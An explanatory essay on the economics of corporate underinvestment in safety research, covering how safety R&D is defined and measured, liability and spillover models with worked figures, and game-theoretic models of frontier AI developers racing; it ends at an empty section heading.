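# Why firms underinvest in safety research and what evidence shows about fixing it

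## Safety research and the meaning of underinvestment

Safety research is research whose main purpose is to make harm from a product less likely or less severe. A drug company does safety research when it investigates why a medicine damages the livers of a few patients, and a chemical company does it when it looks for a solvent that won't poison the workers who handle it. The same companies also do capability research, whose main purpose is to make a product do more, work better or arrive sooner. Both draw on one budget and often the same scientists, so managers have to decide how much of each to do.

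Economists have several reasons to expect managers to fund too little safety research. Much of the harm from a dangerous product falls on people outside the company, and much of the benefit from a safety discovery goes to competitors who paid nothing for it. Governments and courts have tried to correct this with liability, spending requirements, prizes, purchasing rules and disclosure, mostly in older industries. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem. They divide money, staff and compute (the chips and running time that models need) between making their models more capable and making them safer.

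### What counts as safety research

Much of the work that keeps products safe isn't research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which sets the rules national statisticians use to measure research and development (R&D), defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new applications for it. A project must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, planned and budgeted, and able to produce results that others could reproduce or use. Routine tests don't count, even when research staff run them, and neither does routine compliance with inspections and regulations. In one of the manual's examples, a routine autopsy is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D.

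The table below applies the distinction to four industries. Only its first row is safety research.

| Activity | Drugs | Software | Chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finding out why a medicine harms some patients' hearts | Inventing a new encryption technique | Finding the conditions in which a reaction runs out of control | Developing a way to detect when a model deceives its users |
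| Capability research | Searching for a molecule that shrinks tumours faster | Designing a faster search algorithm | Developing a catalyst that raises output | Developing a training method that improves a model's programming |
| Routine testing | Checking each batch for purity | Running a standard security scan before release | Checking pressure valves on schedule | Running an existing set of harmful requests on a new model |
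| Legal compliance | Sending side-effect reports to the regulator | Preparing records for a privacy audit | Filing an emergency plan | Publishing a safety report that a law requires |
| Day-to-day security | Guarding patients' trial records | Installing patches and watching for intruders | Controlling access to the plant | Blocking accounts that misuse the model |

The activities in the lower rows may well prevent more harm than the research in the first. A chemical company can't make up for neglected valves with a better theory of runaway reactions. But different pressures affect these activities than affect research, and counting them as research can make a research budget look much larger than it is.

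Testing is the hardest activity to classify as R&D. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) summarises UK tax authority guidance under which a security test counts as R&D if it helps to assess a clear hypothesis, but not if it only confirms that a finished product works. For machine learning, the OECD compares evaluating a new model to a late-stage drug trial, which may or may not be research depending on the uncertainty it resolves. It presumes that monitoring a model after release is not R&D, though a project to build a new automatic monitoring system could qualify separately.

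The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code. Safety research here includes both security research, which deals with attackers, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A model that is well aligned with its user could still be unsafe if the user wants help with a crime.

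Company accounts rarely divide spending along any of these lines. Amazon has declined even to report R&D as a separate item to the US securities regulator. It argued, in a passage quoted by the OECD, that any dividing line "would be imprecise and inconsistent" with how the company innovates. Without a figure for total R&D, outsiders cannot calculate what fraction goes to safety.

### Two borderline cases

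Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to test it on volunteers to learn whether it is safe and effective. Under the OECD's convention, the three phases of clinical trials before approval can all count as R&D. Phase 4 trials, which continue after approval, count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. The R&D total therefore includes the full cost of a large phase 3 trial, which a company runs in good part to show that its drug works. It excludes some of the follow-up of patients after approval, even though that work may have no purpose except safety.

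A phase 3 drug trial tests both effectiveness and safety, so only part of its cost should count as safety spending. Suppose a trial costs $100 million, and the company could have shown the drug's effectiveness with a smaller, shorter trial for $70 million (the figures are invented). The extra $30 million paid for more patients and longer follow-up to catch rarer harms, and in principle it is the best measure of the company's safety spending. Counting the whole $100 million would include money the company would have spent anyway to get the drug to market. Counting nothing, because the trial's main purpose is to win approval for a useful drug, would leave out work that does look for harm. In practice, outsiders almost never see what the smaller trial would have cost, so estimates of drug safety spending depend heavily on which rule the estimator picks.

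In AI, safety research is harder to separate from work that makes products more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the safety rationale, which is that training makes harmless answers more likely if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour. But raters also reward useful answers. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use the technique, and OpenAI says it does so to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned".

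Early experiments found that the same training can make a model both safer and more capable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that training with human feedback made small models worse at a wide range of tests, but improved the results of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on tasks without worked examples. The training also made models already trained on code better at programming. The paper found some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests that the two aims are at least partly separable.

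Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with tests of general capability. They combined the scores of dozens of models on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests followed it. For two popular tests of whether people prefer a model's answers, the correlations with capability were 78.7 and 62.1 percent. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the preference tests looked much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety research should mean work on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) similarly proposes judging work by whether it improves the balance of safety to capability.

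These standards evaluate research by its effects, which is reasonable because effects are what everyone cares about. But they are awkward for judging a budget. A company has to allocate money before it knows the results, and a correlation across models describes a test more than the research behind any one model. A project could also make a model much safer and somewhat more capable, and it would be strange to call that a failure of safety research.

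For a budget, it is more workable to classify work by its main purpose. Work on human feedback then falls into three groups. Collecting comparisons to make a chatbot more pleasant or better at drafting emails is capability research, if it is research at all. Studying how raters' mistakes lead a model astray is alignment research. Applying the established method to the next model is mostly neither, because it isn't new. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes the technique as now "a default ingredient".

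Classifying work by its main purpose also has a weakness, because companies can describe their purposes however they like. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, sought a definition that could support legal or voluntary limits on capability work. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the limits. That bias is sensible when a company gains from a generous label, but poor for estimating how much safety research exists, because it pushes the estimate down. The overlap between safety and capability work also matters for policy. In a simulation in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab loses little by committing to a fixed split of its compute before it knows how well safety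 research works, unless safety work also advances capability.

### A low share and too low a share

Underinvestment means spending below the level at which one more dollar of safety research prevents one dollar of expected harm to everyone affected. Expected harm is the probability of harm times its size, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident counts as $10 million. If *s* is spending on safety research and *H(s)* is the expected harm that remains, the total cost to everyone is *s + H(s)*. With steadily diminishing returns, that total is lowest at the level defined above, where −*H′(s)* = 1.

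Suppose a company can buy safety research in steps of $10 million. The first step prevents $60 million of expected harm, the next $25 million, the next $12 million and the one after that $6 million. The best budget for society as a whole is $30 million, since the fourth step costs more than the harm it prevents. But suppose the company bears only a quarter of any harm, through damages and lost sales. To the company, the first step is worth $15 million and the second only $6.25 million. It therefore stops at $10 million, although another $20 million would have prevented $37 million of harm.

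The three quarters of the harm that the company ignores is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Research can also have a spillover, a benefit that rivals and the public get without paying. For example, one chemical company publishes the temperature at which a common compound explodes, and every other company adjusts its equipment. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company with $50 million in assets loses at most $50 million whether its accident costs $60 million or $1 billion. The formal models of the shortfall build on these three ideas.

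This does not determine what the safety share, meaning safety research as a fraction of all R&D, should be. People usually use the safety share because it allows comparisons between companies of different sizes. But the company in the example should spend $30 million on safety research whether the rest of its R&D costs $70 million or $970 million, so the right share would be 30 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. A company with a 30 percent share could also be spending far too little, if its product is dangerous enough that the next $10 million would prevent $50 million of harm.

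Safety's share of R&D compute can also change when the amount of safety research stays the same. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown in AI development with a company whose capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of its compute. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of compute throughout, a hypothetical figure not taken from the paper, its share of R&D compute would rise from about 6 percent to about 17 percent.

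A company's safety share can also differ widely depending on whether it is measured in money, staff or compute. Anthropic includes the allocation of compute among the figures it publishes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports the company's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share can't represent the whole safety effort. This caution serves Anthropic's interests, but it is correct, because a team of fifty people studying how models reason might use very few chips. A high share of staff would also be an incomplete measure if the team couldn't get the compute it needed.

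A low share is therefore a reason to look further. To show that it is too low, someone has to estimate what additional research would achieve, or at least show that the company ignores a large part of the harm.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can show that underinvestment follows from certain assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but not whether real companies meet them. A model's estimate of the shortfall is only as reliable as its inputs.

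Accounts and surveys show what companies spend, or say they spend. The OECD worries that some companies report all their technology work as research when they answer R&D surveys. Even accurate spending figures would not be enough to tell whether companies spend too little.

Case histories follow one company or one disaster in detail. They are often the only way to learn why managers cancelled a safety project, because court records and internal emails sometimes include the reason. Their weakness is selection, since people write about plants that exploded and seldom about similar plants where the same shortcuts happened not to cause an explosion.

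To find out whether a policy changes spending, researchers would ideally assign it to companies at random. Governments hardly ever allow this, so researchers look for natural experiments, which are changes in law or circumstances that affect some firms and not others, and compare the two groups. A typical example is a new liability law that applies in one state but not its neighbour.

The usual way to analyse such a change is difference-in-differences, which compares the before-and-after change in the affected group with the same change in the unaffected group. Here are invented figures for average safety research per company, in millions of dollars:

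| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under the law | 10 | 16 |
| Companies outside it | 8 | 11 |

Spending per company rose from $10 million to $16 million under the law. It also rose from $8 million to $11 million at companies outside the law, perhaps after a well-publicised accident. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second increase from the first, so the law's estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3, or $3 million per company. Comparing only second-year spending would give $5 million, but that includes the $2 million gap that already existed in the first year.

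That estimate assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly. Researchers usually look at whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but they still have to decide what counts as moving together. If spending in the two groups tends to grow by the same percentage instead of the same number of dollars, the first group would have reached $13.75 million without the law, and the estimated effect shrinks to $2.25 million.

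Companies that expect a law may raise their spending early, which makes the "before" figure too high and the law's effect look too small. Companies the law doesn't cover may copy those it does, which also makes the effect look too small. Relabelling makes it look too large. If the law rewards safety research, some companies will start describing existing work as safety research, and their measured spending on it will rise even though the work hasn't changed. Looking at injuries or recalls as well as budgets helps with this problem, and also tests whether the additional research did any good.

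The method is especially hard to apply to frontier AI. Only a handful of companies develop it, they sell in most of the same markets, and a law that applies to one tends to apply to the others. That leaves few companies for the second row of the table, which is why so much of the useful evidence comes from drugs, software and chemicals.

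## Why a profit-seeking firm spends too little on safety: the economic models

Economists model the shortfall in safety spending by specifying the loss an accident would cause, how much research lowers the probability of an accident, and how much of that loss the company would bear. One small model of this kind can represent most of the arguments about underinvestment. Its figures are invented, but using the same ones throughout makes the causes comparable.

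### One firm and one accident

Suppose a firm is about to sell a product that could cause a single large accident, which would do *L* dollars of harm. The accident has probability *p* if the firm does no safety research, and *p*·exp(−*s*/*k*) if it spends *s* dollars on it. Each additional *k* dollars cuts the remaining probability by about 63 percent, so a larger *k* means the research is harder. Let *p* be 0.2, *L* be $10 billion and *k* be $100 million. Then each $69 million or so of research halves the remaining chance of an accident.

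The remaining expected harm is *pL*·exp(−*s*/*k*), so one more dollar of research reduces it by (*pL*/*k*)·exp(−*s*/*k*) dollars. Setting that reduction equal to one dollar gives society's best budget, *s* = *k*·ln(*pL*/*k*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here *pL* is $2 billion, or 20 times *k*, and ln 20 is about 3, so the best budget is about $300 million. That leaves a 1 percent chance of an accident, and reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

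If the firm bears only a fraction *a* of the harm, it repeats the calculation with *aL* in place of *L* and spends *k*·ln(*apL*/*k*), or nothing if *apL* is no larger than *k*.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Research spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $300m | 1% | $100m | $400m |
| Half | $230m | 2% | $200m | $430m |
| A quarter | $161m | 4% | $400m | $561m |
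| A tenth | $69m | 10% | $1,000m | $1,069m |
| A twentieth | $0 | 20% | $2,000m | $2,000m |

The firm in the last row spends nothing because its first dollar of research would lower its own expected loss by exactly a dollar, and every later dollar would lower it by less. Even careful managers would make this choice if they counted only the firm's own costs and losses.

A firm that bears half the harm does nearly as well as one that bears all of it. Research has diminishing returns, so the early work does most of the good, and even a modest share of the harm gives a firm enough reason to fund it. If the model is roughly right, a policy that raised a firm's share from a twentieth to a half would achieve most of the possible benefit without making the firm pay for every dollar of harm.

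A firm that spends anything on safety research falls short of the best budget by *k*·ln(1/*a*), where *k* reflects the difficulty of the research and *a* is the share of the harm the firm bears. The shortfall doesn't depend on the size or probability of the accident. With *k* at $100 million, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends about $139 million too little. If *k* were $200 million, the best budget would rise to about $460 million, but the same firm would spend only $183 million, leaving a shortfall of about $277 million.

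### Firms that cannot pay

For a judgment-proof firm, the share *a* depends on its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that under strict liability, where an injurer is liable for any accident it causes however careful it was, such firms take no care if they have very few assets. Above some level of assets they take some care, and they take more as their assets grow.

In the worked model, a firm with $2.5 billion in assets can lose at most a quarter of the $10 billion in possible harm, so it spends $161 million on safety. A firm with $500 million or less spends nothing. If the possible harm grew to $100 billion, the best budget would rise to about $530 million, but the firm with $2.5 billion would still spend $161 million, because the most it could lose would still be $2.5 billion, now a fortieth of the harm.

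Limited assets also lead firms to sell products that they shouldn't sell at all. The accident risk costs the firm with $2.5 billion in assets about $261 million in research and expected payments. Suppose the product would earn the firm $300 million before those costs and benefit nobody else. The firm will launch it, although the risk would cost society as a whole at least $400 million even with the best research budget.

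Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Proper care then removes the liability entirely instead of making it less likely. Suppose the court demands the full $300 million of research. A firm with $4 billion in assets would spend $208 million under strict liability, but under negligence it prefers to spend the $300 million. The firm with $2.5 billion does not, because being negligent costs it only $261 million. In this model the rule works for firms with assets above *L*/e, or about $3.7 billion (e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718). The court must also know how much research was enough, which is much harder to judge than whether a company fitted a guard rail.

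Liability insurance could in principle correct the incentive, since an insurer would charge a careless client more. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover at a fair price would cost the firm in the example $100 million on top of $300 million of research, compared with $261 million for going without insurance. Most of the premium would pay for harm that the firm would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell showed that firms indifferent to risk never buy such cover, and that risk-averse firms buy it only above a certain level of assets. Even then, they take the right amount of care only if the insurer can observe it. Insurers can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but they have more trouble checking how well it trains its operators. Research is probably also harder to check.

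*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews several reasons to think the basic result is too pessimistic (Trout works for a company that insures AI). One is that some of the money a firm spends on care would otherwise go to victims in a bankruptcy, so care is in effect cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy. This matters little when accidents are unlikely. At a 4 percent chance of an accident, a dollar of research still costs the owners about 96 cents.

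A more important objection is that when a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the firm with $2.5 billion also expected future profits worth $5 billion, it would have $7.5 billion at stake and would spend about $271 million on safety. With $10 billion of future profits, it would spend slightly more than is best for society. But Trout also describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident cuts its safety spending to stay in business, and spends even less than in the basic judgment-proof model.

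How far this applies to frontier AI developers depends on the size of the harm. Trout compared a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, with developers' finances in mid-2025. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily have paid it, while several startups probably could not. Far fewer companies could pay for harms in the hundreds of billions.

### Findings that rivals can use

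Even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes may do too little research, because some of the benefits spill over to others. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, made this argument about research in general. Nelson noted that basic research often produces results that are useful in fields far from the business of the firm that paid for it. Arrow added that information is hard to sell because it costs very little to copy and a buyer can't judge its value without seeing it, by which time the buyer already has it.

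Suppose three firms like the one above sell similar products and share all their safety findings, so that a dollar spent by any of them lowers the probability of an accident at each. Each firm bears the full cost of its own accident. Once the three have spent $300 million between them, no firm gains by spending more, because another dollar would lower its own expected accident costs by only a dollar, although it would lower the three firms' combined costs by three dollars. The joint budget that minimizes their total costs, including safety spending, is *k*·ln(3*pL*/*k*), or about $409 million. Stopping at $300 million raises that total by about $90 million.

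The model doesn't determine who pays the $300 million, and each firm would prefer that the other two pay it. The gap grows slowly with more firms, as *k* times the logarithm of the number of firms.

The three firms are better off sharing their findings than keeping them secret. If they kept them secret, each would spend $300 million on its own, for a total of about $900 million, and each would still have a 1 percent chance of an accident. They would pay three times as much for the same safety, so a higher safety budget should not be an aim in itself. The firms need a way to share the cost of the research as well as the findings.

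Trout gives American car insurers as an example of such an arrangement. They jointly fund an institute that rates cars for crashworthiness and develops safety technology. A few large insurers could agree on this more easily than millions of drivers, and they gain from fewer crashes whichever manufacturer sells the car. In AI, Trout expects spillovers and the high upfront cost of safety research to distort the largest developers' choices more than any inability to pay damages does. A major accident at one developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each firm's safety work helps protect its rivals' reputations without their paying for it.

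The causes can also add up. If the three firms share their findings and each bears only a quarter of the harm from its own accidents, they spend a total of $161 million, while the best budget is still $409 million.

### Buyers who cannot see safety

When the people at risk are the firm's own customers, lower prices can make the firm bear the cost of harm even without a lawsuit. Suppose the firm pays a quarter of the harm in damages and its buyers bear the rest. If buyers can see how safe the product is, they will reduce what they pay by the harm they expect to bear. The firm then bears the cost of all the harm, through damages or lower prices, so it spends the full $300 million on safety.

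Suppose one firm spends $300 million on safety research and its rival spends $161 million. The first firm's product has a 1 percent chance of an accident, compared with 4 percent for the rival's. The lower risk is worth $225 million to the first firm's buyers and saves the firm $75 million in expected damages. If buyers can see the difference and pay for it, the extra $139 million of research more than pays for itself. If they can't see it, the two products sell for the same price and the safer firm ends up about $64 million behind its rival, so it will probably spend less on safety next time.

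George Akerlof described the general version of this problem in 1970, with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and the price falls again. The security researcher Ross Anderson applied the argument to software in 2001. Customers had no good way to tell secure products from insecure ones, so they had no reason to pay more for security, and developers had little reason to provide it.

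Sellers of safe products try to let buyers know they are safe. In a 1995 model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, a firm does research to make its product safer, and buyers then try to infer the result from its price. Trout, drawing on Daughety and Reinganum's later surveys, reports that firms generally take less care the less buyers can see of a product's safety. More liability can help when buyers can't fully see how safe a product is, including when they can infer something from the price. It has mixed effects when firms can show safety in other ways, such as disclosure or outside certification.

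In the worked model, the firm would spend much more on safety, about $253 million, if buyers could detect half of the difference in risk. But making risk visible to buyers only helps to the extent that they are the ones who get hurt. A company may buy a cheap solvent even if it knows the solvent is dangerous to people living near the factory that makes it.

### Managers who leave before the harm arrives

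The managers who set research budgets stay for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. The model so far leaves this out, because it treats the firm as a single decision-maker who will still be there when the accident happens. Trout cites a large body of sociological research on managers who resist safety spending when it conflicts with profits, and notes that short tenures make it hard to hold anyone responsible for preventing very rare accidents.

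Suppose the accident is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years, and the manager who sets the research budget will stay for five. A manager who cares only about accidents before leaving ignores three quarters of the expected harm. Research spending then falls to $161 million, even at a firm that bears all the harm it causes. If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, the manager counts a quarter of that quarter, or a sixteenth of the total, and the budget is $22 million.

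Underestimating the risk has the same effect, because *a* and *p* enter the formula in the same way. A manager who thinks the chance of an accident is 5 percent when it is really 20 percent will spend as if the firm bore a quarter of the harm. According to the psychological studies Trout reviews, people often round very small probabilities down to zero. But they sometimes greatly overweight them, particularly after a vivid event, so misjudging the risk does not always lead to underspending. Firms in older industries that have already seen a catastrophe tend to manage such risks better.

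Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. With AI, responsibility for a harm can be split among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the company that deployed it and the user. Each may expect to bear only a small share.

### The 37 percent ceiling

The right amount for a firm to spend on preventing losses can still be far below the losses it expects. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) derives a maximum of 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect if it added no security.

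In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm owns some information, such as a list of customers. Attackers try to steal it with probability *t*, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, and a successful attack costs the firm a fixed sum. Spending *z* on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is at most about 37 percent of the loss expected without that spending, for two families of curves. In the first, spending *z* reduces the chance of success from *v* to *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, and in the second to *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The best amount is often much lower than 37 percent. In the first family with β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent.

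In the worked model, too, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. Let *x* stand for *pL*/*k*. The best budget divided by the expected loss is then ln(*x*)/*x*, which has slope (1 − ln *x*)/*x*². The ratio therefore rises until *x* is e, where it equals 1/e, and then falls. When *x* is 20, the best budget is 15 percent of the expected loss. The ceilings match because the second of the two families is the same exponential curve in another notation, with *k* equal to 1/(α·ln(1/*v*)).

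In that family, *k* grows without limit as *v* approaches 1, so very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb give an example with a potential loss of $400,000 in which the firm should invest only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it security spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. A firm that spends nothing on a serious risk may therefore be making the right choice if safety research is that unproductive.

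The ceiling depends on the strong assumptions that the firm faces one threat in one period, is indifferent to risk, and can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and left open whether the ceiling holds for other smooth curves. It does fail when research comes in large lumps. Suppose one $1.5 billion project would eliminate a $2 billion expected loss, and anything smaller would achieve nothing. The project is worth doing, even though it costs 75 percent of the expected loss. Some safety problems may be like this, with research reducing the risk very little until someone solves them.

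The ceiling is also based on the firm's own loss, which seriously limits its use for protecting the public. A firm that bears a quarter of the $2 billion in expected harm has an expected loss of $500 million, so its ceiling is $184 million. Even if it followed the rule exactly, it would still spend less than the $300 million that would be best for everyone.

### The case that markets supply enough safety

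Some economists doubt that firms underinvest in safety by much, at least for products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. Trout reports Polinsky and Shavell's argument that market pressure can partly or fully replace liability as an incentive for safety, because customers who expect a product to hurt them pay less for it or buy elsewhere. When customers can't easily judge safety, a firm's concern for its reputation can provide some of the same incentive. Firms that sell close substitutes may even overinvest in safety, since each can win customers from the others by being slightly safer.

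These arguments are good when applied to drills and family cars, but weaker for a chemical leak or a computer virus, where the victims are often strangers to the company and customers lose nothing by choosing the more dangerous supplier.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the argument about competition to AI. In the paper's setup, one provider trains an AI model and sells access to several competing firms, which use it to cut their costs. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a customer service chatbot that might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines and lost reputation, while the provider pays nothing directly.

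Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. By the paper's formulas, if three agencies sell nearly identical trips (0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in costs is worth about 2.6 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry.

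With enough competition, firms also invest more than the level that maximises combined industry profit and consumer benefit. This takes three firms at a similarity of 0.9 and eight at 0.5. But this measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so investing above that level doesn't mean that there is enough safety. When Tsoy adds that harm in an extension, the best level of investment rises if research can remove most of it. If most of it is unavoidable, the best level can fall, because safer models are cheaper to use and more use means more accidents.

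More competition can reduce total investment in safety, because each firm sells less as others enter the market and so earns a smaller return on its safety work. This can happen even while each firm spends more than would be best for the industry as a whole.

The provider is in a weaker position to profit from safety because its work benefits every agency, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it captures half of the agencies' gain, much like the firm in the worked model that bears half the harm. Charging by the amount of text processed gives it a smaller share and leads it to invest less. The agencies would sometimes be better off paying the provider together for more safety, but each bargains alone. Competition among the agencies partly offsets this by making them more eager for a safe model, so Tsoy concludes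 only that the provider may underinvest.

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change this result, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone invests as before. Adding new liability increases investment if research can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it may reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

Tsoy's results are a reasonable guide to everyday errors, which become steadily rarer as developers add training data and whose costs fall largely on companies that chose to use the AI model. Tsoy's economic model explicitly excludes catastrophic harm, where damages could exceed what any of the firms own and most victims would not be customers. The results are also of little use for understanding races between developers, because adding rival providers to the economic model changes fees but not safety investment.

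## Models and experiments on AI developers in a race

In Tsoy's model, firms compete for customers, and none of them gains a lasting advantage by being first. Models of an AI race add a prize for whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system. Safety work then costs money and also makes a developer more likely to lose the race, because it takes time or compute.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely,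 and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams choose their safety before they know how capable anyone is, and all choose the same level *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that raises its safety slightly gains in proportion to 1/*n*, because its own safety matters only if it wins. But its chance of winning falls at a rate of 1/μ, and losing instead of winning lowers its expected payoff by *es*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*ne*). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

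With μ equal to 1, the formula gives these chances of a disaster:

| Number of teams | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by cutting safety.

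*Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. When two teams with *e* and μ equal to 1 know each other's capability, the weaker team will cut its safety to almost nothing whenever that lets it win. The stronger team must therefore keep its safety level no higher than its lead. The lead averages a third, so safety does too, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

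In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager asked how the price of compute affects such a race. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. More expensive compute leaves them with less of both, so it reduces the danger only if performance falls more than safety does. In races between equally matched developers, this happens when performance grows faster than safety as spending increases. Subsidizing a developer usually makes the race safer if that developer is much more careful than its rivals, but can make the race more dangerous if it is only somewhat more careful.

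*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a firm that dropped out would probably suffer the same catastrophe from a rival's AGI.

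Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### When rivals are willing to wait

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, with a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If it goes above, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.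 A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

In the simplest case, the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms race at full speed instead of keeping to the safe speed *g*, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is larger than this difference, both firms are better off keeping to the safe speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

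A leader has more to lose by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so slowing to the safe speed reduces the growth of the leader's profits by (1 − *g*)α. The leader slows only if λ is larger than that amount.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard below 0.5, the firms race. With a hazard above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival didn't. Between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If each expects the other to race, both race. Both would be better off pacing, and they can keep doing so if each expects that breaking away would start an endless race.

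Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.8 would be enough to rule out perpetual racing. Safety research by universities or governments could therefore also make firms more willing to wait. But the threshold in this model rises regardless of what firms do, so the model can't predict how much they would spend on safety research themselves.

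Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals learn about a new model only when a firm deploys it, the firm can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it builds. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing can then last only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

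This result differs from the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous because the two models describe different situations. When teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close just gives them a reason to cut safety. When they can respond to each other, each can use that knowledge to punish a rival that stops cooperating. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if companies share information repeatedly and early enough for rivals to react.

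### Three labs in Gan's race

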